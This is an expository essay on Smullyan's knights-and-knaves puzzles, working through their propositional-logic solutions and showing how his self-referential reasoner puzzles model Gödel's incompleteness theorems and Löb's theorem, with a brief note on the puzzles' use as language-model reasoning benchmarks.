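# Smullyan's knights and knaves: from island puzzles to Gödel's and Löb's theorems

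## The island of knights and knaves and how its puzzles are solved

In a family of logic puzzles, every native of an imaginary island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Knights and knaves look alike, so a visitor who wants to know who is who, or whether there is gold on the island, can only reason from what the natives say. Raymond Smullyan (1919–2017), an American mathematical logician, stage magician and concert pianist, introduced the names in *What Is the Name of This Book?* (1978).

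Smullyan meant the island puzzles to teach as well as amuse. In *Games for Your Mind*, his history of logic puzzles, Rosenhouse (2020) describes the island as a device for teaching deep questions in mathematical logic, especially Kurt Gödel's two theorems about what mathematical systems cannot prove. Smullyan took the idea further in *Forever Undecided* (1987), where natives make statements about what their visitor will come to believe. That later work uses a few logical techniques, which are easiest to learn from the ordinary puzzles.

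### The puzzles before Smullyan

Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars are older than Smullyan's island. In 1931 Nelson Goodman, then 24 and later a well-known philosopher, published one anonymously in the *Boston Post*. According to Futility Closet's *A Confusing Country* (2021), he afterwards called it "by far the most popular and widely circulated of all my writings."

Goodman's country has nobles, who never lie, and hunters, who never tell the truth. Ahmed says either "I am a noble" or "I am a hunter", but the reader does not learn which. Ali then reports that Ahmed said "I am a hunter", and adds that Azab is a hunter. Azab says that Ahmed is a noble. The key is that Ahmed cannot have called himself a hunter, because a noble would be lying and a hunter would be telling the truth. Ali's report is therefore false, so Ali is a hunter. His claim that Azab is a hunter must also be false, so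 Azab is a noble. Since Azab tells the truth, Ahmed is a noble too.

Maurice Kraitchik, a Belgian mathematician, published a close variant of this puzzle in *Mathematical Recreations*, about two groups he called the Arbus and the Bosnins. ProofWiki's *Book:Maurice Kraitchik/Mathematical Recreations* dates the book to 1942, eleven years after Goodman's puzzle. Smullyan did not claim to have invented the form. He opens his chapter on the island with what he calls an "old problem" before presenting puzzles of his own.

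### Turning speech into formulas

Common sense solves these puzzles one at a time. *Forever Undecided* has a method that treats them all alike, and it needs some notation from propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with how whole statements combine. Letters such as p and q stand for statements, each of them true or false. The symbol ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", and p ∨ q means "p or q, or both". For "if p, then q" logicians write p → q, and for "p if and only if q" they write p ≡ q. Finally, ⊥ stands for some fixed false statement, such as "two plus two equals five". Whether a combination is true depends only on whether its parts are:

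| Formula | True when | False when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false | p is true |
| p ∧ q | both parts are true | at least one part is false |
| p ∨ q | at least one part is true | both parts are false |
| p → q | p is false, or q is true, or both | p is true and q is false |
| p ≡ q | p and q have the same truth value | p and q differ |

In the row for p → q, the if-then statement is false only when p is true and q is false, so it counts as true whenever p is false. This tends to bother people because it sounds odd in conversation, but several of the puzzles depend on it. The row for p ≡ q is simpler, since the statement is true when p and q have the same truth value and false otherwise. Nautilus' *How to Solve the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* compares ≡ to a multiplication sign, since two positives or two negatives give a positive.

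Now for the translation. Let k be the proposition that the native who is speaking is a knight, and suppose that he asserts p. If he is a knight, p is true. Conversely, if p is true, he is a knight, because knaves never make true statements. So k and p are both true or both false, which is to say:

**k ≡ p**

The visitor knows that k ≡ p is true, but not whether k is true or whether p is true. *Forever Undecided* reduces a whole puzzle to formulas of this kind, with a separate letter for each native (k₁, k₂ and so on) and one formula for each statement. The solver then finds every assignment of "true" and "false" to the letters that makes all the formulas true. The visitor can conclude whatever holds in all of those assignments.

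Smullyan notes that the device works when the puzzle supplies the statements and asks what follows from them, but that a puzzle asking the solver to invent a statement or a question takes more thought. The device also depends on everyone being a knight or a knave. Some of the 1978 puzzles add a third type, "normals", who sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth, so a normal's saying p does not establish k ≡ p.

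### "We are both knaves"

A census taker asks a married couple which of them, if either, is a knight. The husband answers, "We are both knaves."

Let k₁ be the proposition that the husband is a knight and k₂ the proposition that his wife is. He has asserted ¬k₁ ∧ ¬k₂, so the census taker knows that k₁ ≡ (¬k₁ ∧ ¬k₂). With two people there are four cases to check (T for true, F for false):

| k₁ (husband) | k₂ (wife) | ¬k₁ ∧ ¬k₂ | k₁ ≡ (¬k₁ ∧ ¬k₂) |
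|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | F |
| T | F | F | F |
| F | T | F | **T** |
| F | F | T | F |

Only the third row is consistent, so the husband is a knave and his wife is a knight. The same answer follows without the table. No knight would call himself a knave, so the husband is a knave. His statement that they are both knaves is therefore false, so his wife must be a knight.

At the next house the husband says that *at least one* of the couple is a knave. The formula becomes k₁ ≡ (¬k₁ ∨ ¬k₂), which is true only in the row where the husband is a knight and the wife is a knave. Changing "and" to "or" has reversed the types of husband and wife. The census taker can work out both spouses' types from either husband's statement, even though the first husband lied.

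### The native whom nobody heard

In the "old problem" from the 1978 book, three natives, A, B and C, are standing in a garden. A stranger asks A whether he is a knight or a knave, and A mumbles an answer the stranger cannot make out. The stranger asks B what A said. B replies that A called himself a knave. "Don't believe B," says C, "he is lying!" What are B and C?

Let a, b and c be the propositions that A, B and C are knights, and let s be the proposition that A said he was a knave. If s were true, the translation would give a ≡ ¬a. No statement has the same truth value as its negation, so s is false. B asserted s, which gives b ≡ s, so B is a knave. C said that B was lying, which gives c ≡ ¬b, so C is a knight. The stranger learns nothing about A, since a knight and a knave would both have answered "I am a knight".

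Smullyan noticed that C's statement isn't needed to solve this puzzle, because B's own statement shows that he is a knave. So he wrote a version that does need C. The stranger asks A how many knights there are among the three, A mumbles, B reports that A said there was one, and C again calls B a liar. B and C contradict each other, so exactly one of them is a knight. "There is exactly one knight among us" is therefore true if and only if A is a knave. For A, saying this would be equivalent to saying "I am a knave", which neither a knight nor a knave can say. So B's report is false, and as before, B is a knave and C is a knight.

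### Why this is not the liar paradox

No native can say "I am a knave", a claim that closely resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". If the liar sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. The sentence can still be written down, but we can't consistently call it true or false.

The formula k ≡ ¬k is a contradiction, so the rules of the island and the report that a native said "I am a knave" cannot both be right. If the rules hold, no native said it, and no contradiction arises. A traveller who did hear a native say it would learn that the rules do not hold on that island.

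Smullyan makes the point with two craftsmen. Bellini puts only true inscriptions on his signs, Cellini puts only false ones on his, and nobody else makes signs. Suppose a sign reads "This sign was made by Cellini". Neither man can have made it. Yet the inscription has a clear meaning, since it is a claim about who made an object, so the fault must be in the story. Smullyan calls the puzzle "not really a paradox, but a swindle". "I am a knave" is also an ordinary claim, about what sort of person the speaker is.

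Smullyan diagnoses the liar sentence differently. To know what would make a sentence true, one must first know what it means, but the meaning of the liar sentence depends on what would make it true. He calls such circular sentences "not well-grounded". He does not object to self-reference itself; "This sentence has five words" is clear and true. He grants that the matter is controversial, and one can accept what he says about the island without accepting his account of the liar.

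Two statements that natives could make separately can also be impossible together. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "A is a knight". The formulas are a ≡ ¬b and b ≡ a, which combine into the contradiction a ≡ ¬a, so no pair of natives could make both statements.

### "If I am a knight, then p"

Someone asks a native whether he is a knight. "If I'm a knight," he replies, "then I'll eat my hat!" Smullyan asks the reader to prove that the man has to eat his hat.

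The reply sounds noncommittal, and yet it settles everything. Let p be any proposition at all, and suppose that a native says "If I am a knight, then p". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose, for the moment, that the speaker is a knight.
2. Then his statement is true: if he is a knight, then p.
3. From steps 1 and 2, p is true.
4. So the supposition that he is a knight leads to p. In other words, it has now been proved, without supposing anything, that if he is a knight, then p.
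5. But that is exactly what he said. He made a true statement, so he is a knight.
6. From steps 4 and 5, p is true.

The rule for if-then statements gives a shorter proof. If the speaker were a knave, "I am a knight" would be false, and an if-then statement with a false first half is true. A knave would then have made a true statement, which is impossible. So he is a knight, his statement is true, and p follows. In symbols, k ≡ (k → p) is true only when k and p are both true.

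The longer proof takes more time to check but is more instructive, and it has the same structure as the proof of Löb's theorem, a result about provability and belief.

The native's statement is evidence for p, just as a reading on a reliable gauge is evidence of the pressure. Readers often feel cheated at this point, as if he could make anything true by talking, but what he can say depends on what is already true. If there is no gold on the island, no native can say "If I am a knight, then there is gold on this island", for the same reason that none can say "I am a knave". To see the connection, replace p with the false proposition ⊥. Then k → ⊥ has the same truth values as ¬k, so "If I am a knight, then two plus two equals five" is equivalent to "I am a knave".

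Small changes of wording change what the visitor learns. *Forever Undecided* works through the main variants:

| The native says | The visitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| "I am a knight and p" | k → p: if he is a knight, p is true |
| "I am a knight or p" | p → k: if p is true, he is a knight |
| "If I am a knight, then p" | k ∧ p: he is a knight and p is true |
| "I am a knight if and only if p" | p, but nothing about the native |

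The last of these, whose formula is k ≡ (k ≡ p), is the most useful to a visitor. If k is true, then k ≡ p is true, and so p is true. If k is false, then k ≡ p is false, so p differs from k and is therefore true. The native's type doesn't affect the result because k occurs twice, just as multiplying by the same sign twice changes nothing.

### One question for any fact

A visitor can ask a native, "Is it the case that you are a knight if and only if p?" instead of waiting for him to volunteer such a statement. Smullyan credits the puzzle behind this question to Goodman. For example, p can be "there is gold on this island", assuming that the native knows whether there is.

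| Native | Is p true? | Truthful answer | What he says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Knight | No | No | **No** |
| Knave | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Knave | No | Yes | **No** |

In the third row, the native is a knave and there is gold, so "you are a knight" is false and "there is gold" is true. Because the two statements differ in truth value, the truthful answer is no, and the knave says yes. In every row the answer is yes exactly when p is true. The visitor therefore learns whether p is true without learning whether the native is a knight or a knave.

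In the 1978 book Smullyan calls this the "fundamental principle", and it can work even when one of the islanders is normal. Suppose that at most one of A, B and C is normal, the rest are knights or knaves, and the visitor may ask two questions to find out about the gold. She first asks A whether his being a knight is equivalent to B's being normal. If A is not normal, the principle applies, so "yes" means that B is normal and C is not, while "no" means that B is not normal. If A is normal, his answer is uninformative, but neither B nor C is normal. She therefore puts the gold question to C after a "yes" and to B after a "no".

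A single yes-or-no question cannot establish two independent facts, because its answer separates only two possibilities. If the visitor wants to know both whether the native is a knight and whether there is gold, she has four possibilities to tell apart.

### The Gödelian islands of 1978

The closing chapter of *What Is the Name of This Book?* already uses an island to present Gödel's theorem. Some of the island's knights are "established", meaning that they have in some sense proved themselves. The established knights form a club, the people outside any club also form a club, and for every club, at least one native claims to be a member. So somebody claims to belong to the club of everyone who is not an established knight. A knave could not say this, because it would be true of him. The speaker is therefore a knight, and since his claim is true, he is not established.

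In the mathematical version, true sentences of a system replace knights, and provable sentences replace established knights. The speaker corresponds to a sentence that is true but that the system cannot prove. If the knaves formed a club, somebody would have to claim membership, but nobody on the island can say "I am a knave". The knaves therefore form no club, and neither do the knights. This corresponds to Alfred Tarski's result that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences. Smullyan admits that showing that real systems meet the conditions is laborious, and that his version relies on the notion of truth, which Gödel's original proof did not use.

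### The puzzles as tests for language models

With n natives there are 2ⁿ assignments of knights and knaves to check, so a program can generate puzzles of any size and mark the answers. This has made the puzzles popular with people who study language models. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) introduced a set of them called TruthQuest. All the models tested, which dated from mid-2024, had significant difficulty, and the better ones made mistakes mainly in working out what follows from a false statement.

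*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) tries to distinguish reasoning from recall by pairing puzzles with slightly altered copies, for which remembered answers are no help. Each copy replaces either a native's whole statement or a single component of it.

By 2025, researchers were using the puzzles to train language models. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) uses them because they require a lot of reasoning but no specialist knowledge. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses them to study how models switch languages while reasoning.

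The sample puzzle in *Warm Up Before You Train* has four natives, so there are sixteen possible assignments of knight and knave, but it can be solved without checking them all. Liam says that he is a knight if and only if Luke is a knave, so Luke is a knave. Luke called Ella a knave, so Ella is a knight. Ella says that Matthew is not a knight, so Matthew is a knave. Matthew's own statement is therefore false, which means that Liam is a knight.

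## Reasoners with beliefs about their own beliefs, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems

In *Forever Undecided*, the natives also talk about their visitor. A logician lands on the island, and a native tells her, "You will never know that I am a knight."

She first supposes that he is a knave. Then his statement is false, so at some time she will know that he is a knight. But nobody can know something false, so he is a knight, which contradicts the supposition. He must therefore be a knight. But now she knows that he is a knight, which he said she never would, so his statement is false and he is a knave.

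Smullyan first asks who is listening. The native could say the same words to a corpse and be right, since the corpse will never know anything. He could also say them to a deaf visitor, or to one who replies "That's interesting" and walks away. Whether a paradox arises depends on how well the listener reasons, so Smullyan makes that explicit. A *reasoner of type 1* meets two conditions:

- It believes every tautology, meaning every formula that is true whatever the truth values of its letters.
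- If it believes p and believes p → q, then it believes q.

Here "believes" means "believes at some time", and Bp is the proposition that the reasoner believes p. If the reasoner believes the rules of the island, it believes k ≡ p whenever a native tells it p.

The argument needs only one fact about knowledge, which is that whatever someone knows is both true and believed. Smullyan therefore lets "correctly believes p", or p ∧ Bp, stand in for "knows p". The native has asserted ¬(k ∧ Bk), which gives:

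**k ≡ ¬(k ∧ Bk)**

If k were false, the right-hand side would be true and the two sides would differ, so the formula can hold only if k is true. This follows by propositional logic alone, so a type 1 reasoner who believes the formula will also believe k. But then k is true and the reasoner believes it, so the native's statement was false and the native is both a knight and a knave.

Smullyan concludes that no native can say this to a type 1 reasoner who believes the rules. As with "I am a knave", the contradiction shows that the story could not have happened. But here the listener's beliefs help to determine what a native can say.

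### "You will never believe that I am a knight"

Replacing "know" with "believe" removes the impossibility, because people can believe false things. The native now asserts ¬Bk, and the formula is:

**k ≡ ¬Bk**

This can be true in two ways. Either the native is a knight and the reasoner never believes it, or the native is a knave and the reasoner wrongly believes him to be a knight.

An onlooker who knows that this reasoner never believes anything false can rule out the second case and conclude that the native is a knight. The reasoner knows just as much logic, but drawing the same conclusion would make it false. Smullyan explains that the reasoner can't draw it because the onlooker used a premise the reasoner lacks, namely that the reasoner is always accurate.

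A *conceited* reasoner has that premise, because it believes Bp → p for every p. In other words, it believes it cannot be wrong. It gets Bk → ¬k from the native's statement and Bk → k from its conceit. Together these rule out Bk, so it believes ¬Bk. The native said this, so the reasoner also believes k.

The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight, and also that it does not believe this. The second belief is false whether or not the island's rules hold. If they do hold, the native is a knave, so the first belief is false too. The reasoner made this mistake only because it was sure that it could not believe anything false.

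Smullyan calls a reasoner *peculiar* if, for some p, it believes p and believes that it does not believe p. He doubts that a person could be in this state, but it is not a logical contradiction, because p and ¬Bp are different propositions and a type 1 reasoner can believe p without knowing that it does. To derive a contradiction from peculiarity, we have to assume that the reasoner knows something about its own beliefs.

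### Types 1 to 4

Smullyan had presented such reasoners a year before the book, at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in Monterey, California. The paper was Smullyan (1986), *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*. The book defines the types as follows, with each condition applying to all propositions p and q:

| Type | Definition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believes every tautology; believes q if it believes p and p → q | Complete command of propositional logic |
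| 1* | Type 1, and whenever it believes p → q, it believes Bp → Bq | Awareness that believing p would lead it to believe q |
| 2 | Type 1, and believes (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq | Knowledge that it draws the conclusions that its beliefs support |
| 3 | Type 2 and *normal*: whenever it believes p, it believes Bp | Awareness of each belief it has |
| 4 | Type 3, and believes Bp → BBp | Knowledge that it is normal |

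A type 2 reasoner need not be of type 1*, but a type 3 reasoner always is. If a type 3 reasoner believes p → q, then it also believes B(p → q), because it is normal. It believes the type 2 condition, which can be rewritten as B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), so it believes Bp → Bq.

There is no need for a type 5, for a type 4 reasoner who knows that it is of type 4, because every type 4 reasoner already knows this. It believes each tautology, so by normality it believes that it believes each one. It also believes the general statements about how its beliefs lead to other beliefs, and by normality it believes that it believes those too. A type 3 reasoner may not know that it is of type 3, because it can be normal without knowing it.

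So a type 4 reasoner can prove about itself anything that an outsider can prove about all type 4 reasoners using propositional logic. This causes most of the problems described below.

### Believing oneself consistent

A reasoner is *consistent* if it never believes ⊥, the fixed false proposition. It believes itself consistent if it believes ¬B⊥. A type 1 reasoner that believes ⊥ will believe every proposition, since every proposition follows from ⊥.

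Suppose that a reasoner believes k ≡ ¬Bk because a native has told it, "You will never believe that I am a knight." *Forever Undecided* proves four results about what happens next:

| Reasoner | What it believes about itself | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | It is always accurate | Peculiar, and so inaccurate |
| Type 1* | It will never be peculiar | Peculiar |
| Type 3 | It will never be peculiar | Inconsistent |
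| Type 4 | It will always be consistent | Inconsistent |

The first row describes the conceited reasoner. The reasoner in the second row makes a much humbler assumption, that it will never be peculiar, and Smullyan calls the result "a bit sad". A type 1* reasoner can see that if it ever believes the native is a knight, it will also believe what he said, and so be peculiar. Since it is sure this will never happen, it concludes that it will never believe he is a knight. But that is what he said, so it believes he is a knight and becomes peculiar. A type 3 reasoner that makes the same assumption also notices that it believes k, so it believes both Bk and ¬Bk.

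The proof for type 4 is longer, but each step is small:

1. From k ≡ ¬Bk, the reasoner believes k → ¬Bk.
2. Since every type 4 reasoner is of type 1*, it believes Bk → B¬Bk. In words: "If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe that I don't believe it."
3. Since it knows that it is normal, it believes Bk → BBk: "If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe that I do believe it."
4. It knows that believing a proposition and its negation would make it inconsistent, so it believes (BBk ∧ B¬Bk) → B⊥.
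5. From steps 2, 3 and 4, it believes Bk → B⊥: "If I ever believe he is a knight, I will be inconsistent."
6. Now suppose that it believes itself consistent, so that it believes ¬B⊥. With step 5, it believes ¬Bk.
7. From ¬Bk and k ≡ ¬Bk, it believes k.
8. Being normal, it believes Bk. But it believed ¬Bk at step 6, so it is inconsistent.

The reasoner remains consistent through the first five steps. Step 5 is a correct belief and a useful warning. The reasoner first uses its belief in its own consistency at step 6, and it becomes inconsistent at step 8.

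If the reasoner is consistent and the rules hold, it does not believe the native is a knight, because that belief would make it inconsistent. The native's statement is therefore true, and he is a knight. The reasoner can follow this argument as far as "if I am consistent, he is a knight". It can also prove the converse. If the native is a knight, his statement is true and the reasoner does not believe k, so it must be consistent, since an inconsistent reasoner believes everything. The reasoner therefore believes that the native is a knight if and only if it is itself consistent (k ≡ ¬B⊥).

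### The second incompleteness theorem

Those eight steps don't depend on B meaning "believes". For a mathematical system with axioms and rules of proof, let Bp mean that p is provable in the system. (Gödel's own symbol also began with B, for the German *beweisbar*, "provable".) A system is of type 1, 2, 3 or 4 if the propositions it can prove meet the conditions set for the beliefs of a reasoner of that type. A normal system, for example, can prove that p is provable whenever it can prove p.

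The system also needs a counterpart to the native's remark. Smullyan calls a system *Gödelian* if, for some p, it can prove p ≡ ¬Bp. Gödel discovered that the systems he studied contain such sentences, and the method for constructing them needs no island. The result for type 4 reasoners then becomes:

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If a Gödelian system of type 4 is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

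Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The theorem also applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Smullyan's type 4 conditions match ones that logicians already used to prove Gödel's second theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists three "derivability conditions" that such proofs normally rely on, and credits their standard form to Martin Löb in 1955. They correspond to being normal, knowing that one is normal, and the condition that defines type 2. *Abstract Formulation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, a proof written for a computer to check, assumes the same three conditions and a Gödel sentence, and proves step 5 above as a lemma.

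### The first incompleteness theorem

The second theorem is about one particular sentence that a system cannot prove. Gödel's first theorem is that some sentences are *undecidable* in the system, meaning that it can prove neither the sentence nor its negation. The proof assumes less self-knowledge than the second theorem's, but it also requires the reasoner to be *stable*, which means that it believes p whenever it believes Bp. An unstable reasoner believes that it believes some p, but never believes p.

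Let a normal type 1 reasoner believe k ≡ ¬Bk. *Forever Undecided* proves two things:

- **If the reasoner is consistent, it never believes k.** Suppose it did. Being normal, it would believe Bk. From k and k ≡ ¬Bk it would also believe ¬Bk, and so it would be inconsistent.
- **If it is both consistent and stable, it never believes ¬k.** Suppose it did. From ¬k and k ≡ ¬Bk it would believe Bk. Being stable, it would then believe k, and so again it would be inconsistent.

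The reasoner will never decide whether the native is a knight or a knave, hence the book's title. Correspondingly, every consistent, normal, stable Gödelian system of type 1 has an undecidable sentence.

The second theorem needs a more self-aware reasoner because its proof requires the reasoner to carry out the first of these two arguments itself. An outsider can see that believing k would make a normal type 1 reasoner inconsistent, and at step 5 a type 4 reasoner works this out about itself.

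A consistent and stable type 4 reasoner that has heard the native's remark is also undecided about its own consistency. It cannot believe ¬B⊥, by the second theorem, and it cannot believe B⊥, because stability would then make it believe ⊥. Smullyan proves the same of the type G reasoners he reaches through Löb's theorem.

### Weaker assumptions

Stability is a substantial assumption, and Gödel's original proof used a related one called *omega-consistency*. Smullyan explains omega-consistency with a cheque marked "Payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses the cheque, but the holder can never prove that it is bad, because there are always more banks to try.

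For the reasoner, days take the place of banks. Suppose it remembers exactly what it believed on each day. It is omega-inconsistent if, for some p, it believes that it believes p on some day, but also believes of each particular day that it did not believe p then. A reasoner with this kind of memory is stable if it is omega-consistent, because if it believed Bp but never believed p, it would come to rule out each day in turn and so be omega-inconsistent.

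In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser proved incompleteness assuming only ordinary consistency. In Smullyan's version the native says, "You will never believe I'm a knight before you believe I'm a knave." A consistent reasoner with a perfect memory can never believe either. If it comes to believe that the native is a knight, it will never believe that he is a knave, so it believed "knight" first. It remembers this, sees that the native was wrong, and concludes that he is a knave, which makes it inconsistent. If it instead comes to believe that he is a knave, then it believed "knave" first. It remembers this, sees that the native was right, and concludes that he is a knight, so it is again inconsistent. The native's sentence is more complicated, but the reasoner no longer has to be stable.

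An even shorter proof assumes that the reasoner, Paul, is accurate, meaning that he never believes anything false. A native says of him, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." If Paul did believe it, the native would be a knave and Paul would be wrong. So Paul never believes it, which makes the native a knight, and because Paul is accurate, he never believes that the native is a knave either. Paul doesn't need to know any logic or even visit the island. Smullyan was puzzled that elementary textbooks neglect this proof.

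### Can anyone reason like this?

Real people do not believe every tautology. There are infinitely many, and Smullyan concedes that believing them all would take something like immortality. But he treats the reasoner as an idealisation, "so programmed" that it sooner or later arrives at every tautology and every consequence of its beliefs.

Others at the Monterey conference called this "logical omniscience" and treated it as a problem to solve. Rapaport describes several proposals in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a set of reviews of the conference papers. Kurt Konolige gave agents incomplete rules of deduction. Hector Levesque separated what an agent explicitly believes from what merely follows from those beliefs. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. Konolige objected that their agents were still perfect reasoners about those sentences.

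Smullyan's reply is adequate for mathematics. A formal system of type 1 proves all the tautologies in its language, because there is no limit on the length of a proof. The idealisation is less convincing as psychology, because people change their minds. Smullyan counts a reasoner's past, present and future beliefs together, so someone who believes p on Monday and ¬p on Tuesday is inconsistent by his definition. A person who reached step 8 would probably give up one of the beliefs. The tautologies are perhaps a smaller problem, since the eight steps above use only a handful of beliefs, and a patient person could hold all of them.

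The obvious thing to give up is the rules of the island. Smullyan recommends that a visitor who hears "You will never believe that I am a knight" stop believing that every native is a knight or a knave. She then has no reason to believe k ≡ ¬Bk, so this argument no longer shows that believing in her own consistency would make her inconsistent.

In another of Smullyan's puzzles, the only sensible response is to refuse to believe the rules. A native says, "If I am a knight, then you will never believe that I am one." By the rule for "If I am a knight, then p", a reasoner who believes the rules concludes that the native is a knight and that it will never believe he is one. A type 3 reasoner immediately becomes inconsistent, without having assumed anything about itself. Since it does believe that the native is a knight, the rules are false.

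No such refusal is possible in a mathematical system. In Peano arithmetic, p ≡ ¬Bp is a theorem, and removing it would require removing some of the axioms or rules that prove it. Some weaker theories avoid incompleteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication and can prove or refute every sentence in its language. But it leaves out much of what people want arithmetic for.

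### Does the second theorem cast doubt on arithmetic?

Smullyan quotes a populariser who wrote that, because of Gödel's theorem, "we can never know that Arithmetic is consistent", and calls this "sheer nonsense". Even if arithmetic could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he claims to be always truthful, a claim as uninformative as "I am a knight" is on the island.

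The argument is sound, and Chow (2018) makes the same point in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*. But it shows only that the missing proof would have given no reassurance. Smullyan's reason for thinking arithmetic consistent is that it proves only true propositions, and a few distinguished mathematicians have doubted such arguments. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in 2010 that he seriously suspected an inconsistency might turn up in Peano arithmetic. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one, then withdrew the claim when Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found an error.

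The second theorem does rule out one way of reassuring a doubter. David Hilbert had hoped to justify strong systems by proving them consistent in weaker, safer ones. But Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that it is consistent, so no system whose theorems are all theorems of Peano arithmetic can prove it either. The proof need not come from a stronger system, though. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen gave one that uses only a very weak part of arithmetic and one additional principle, which says that certain descending sequences must end. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that principle, but as Chow explains, the weak system with the principle added is neither weaker nor stronger than Peano arithmetic, and a doubter can examine the principle on its own merits.

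Smullyan's summary was that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but even this depends on how consistency is stated. The usual formula is the single sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1." Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, instead treats consistency as an infinite series of sentences, beginning with "0 does not encode such a proof" and "1 does not encode such a proof." He gives a proof of the whole series that can be carried out in Peano arithmetic. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that the series is what "arithmetic is consistent" means, and that the single formula is stronger. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) continues this work on properties expressed as a series.

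The reasoner with a daily memory shows the difference between the two statements. If it is consistent, then for each day it will eventually believe "I did not believe ⊥ on that day". But a type 4 reasoner that has heard the native's remark still cannot believe "I will never believe ⊥" without becoming inconsistent. Gödel's theorem is about the single formula, so Artemov's proof does not contradict it. The dispute is over whether that formula is the right translation of "arithmetic is consistent".

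## Self-fulfilling beliefs and Löb's theorem

A type 4 reasoner who has heard a certain remark becomes inconsistent if he believes he is consistent. In *Forever Undecided*, a different remark leads such a reasoner to a more welcome belief. He has rheumatism and is thinking of trying the island's sulphur baths. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, so if he believes it will work, it will.

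The reasoner trusts his doctor and takes the cure, but the next day he starts to worry. He has no evidence that the cure will work, and none that he will ever believe it will. He explains this to a passing native, who replies, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

This hardly sounds reassuring, since the native may be a knave. But let C be the proposition that the cure will work. The reasoner already believes BC → C, because his doctor said so, and now he also believes:

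**k ≡ (Bk → C)**

From these two beliefs he reasons his way to C:

1. He believes k → (Bk → C), by propositional logic (type 1).
2. He believes Bk → B(Bk → C): "If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said." (Every type 4 reasoner is of type 1*.)
3. He believes Bk → BBk, because he knows that he is normal (type 4).
4. He believes Bk → BC. By steps 2 and 3, believing k would lead him to believe both Bk → C and Bk, and he knows that he draws the conclusions his beliefs support (type 2).
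5. He combines this with the doctor's BC → C and believes Bk → C (type 1).
6. That is exactly what the native said, so he believes k (type 1).
7. Being normal, he believes Bk (type 3).
8. From steps 5 and 7, he believes C (type 1).

Even a discouraging native can have this effect. Suppose he says, "The cure won't work, and you'll believe I'm a knave." The formula k ≡ (¬C ∧ B¬k) is equivalent to ¬k ≡ (B¬k → C), which is the earlier formula with ¬k in place of k. The reasoner concludes that the native is a knave and that the cure will work.

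### Does believing make it so?

The eight steps show only that the reasoner will *believe* C, not that C is true. If the doctor was right, BC → C is true, and since BC is now true as well, the cure works. If the doctor was wrong, the reasoner may believe he is cured while his joints are still sore. Had the doctor told him that he could fly if he believed he could, a similar remark from a native would have convinced him that he could fly.

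The native's remark is no evidence about whether sulphur baths work either. Unlike the native who promised to eat his hat, this one is talking about the reasoner's beliefs, and he can make this remark even if the cure is useless. He would then be a knave, because his remark is false if the reasoner believes he is a knight and the cure fails.

The native supplies a proposition connected in the right way to the reasoner's beliefs. Without one, a type 4 reasoner could go on believing "if I believe it, it will work" without ever believing that it will work.

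### Löb's theorem

On Löb's Island, for any visitor and any proposition q, at least one native tells the visitor, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then q." So for every q, a visitor who believes the rules believes p ≡ (Bp → q) for some p. Smullyan calls any reasoner with such a p for every q *reflexive*, whether or not it has been to the island. The eight steps used only k's formula, so a reflexive type 4 reasoner who believes Bq → q, for example because the doctor said so, will believe q even without a native's statement.

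For a mathematical system, where Bp means that p is provable, the same argument gives:

**Löb's theorem.** In a reflexive system of type 4, if Bp → p is provable, then so is p.

Martin Löb, a German-born logician then at Leeds, proved this for arithmetic in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). He used a method of Gödel's to construct the sentence that takes the native's place. Every formula has a code number, and arithmetic can describe putting a number into a formula. One such formula is "If putting the number *a* into formula number *a* gives something provable, then q". Replacing *a* with this formula's own code number gives a sentence equivalent to "If this sentence is provable, then q."

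By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "if p is provable, then p" (Bp → p) only when it also proves p. The sentence is then trivial, because p implies "if q, then p" for any q. This is surprising because if everything that arithmetic proves is true, then every sentence of the form Bp → p is also true, and one might expect arithmetic to prove them all.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is ⊥. The formula B⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬B⊥, which states that the system is consistent. If the system proves ¬B⊥, it therefore also proves ⊥.

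Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that arithmetic proves Bp → p, and add ¬p to it as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬Bp, the statement that the original system does not prove p. If it does not, adding ¬p to the original system causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so the original system proves p.

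### Henkin's problem

Löb was answering a question that the American logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence expresses its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own *provability* is provable.

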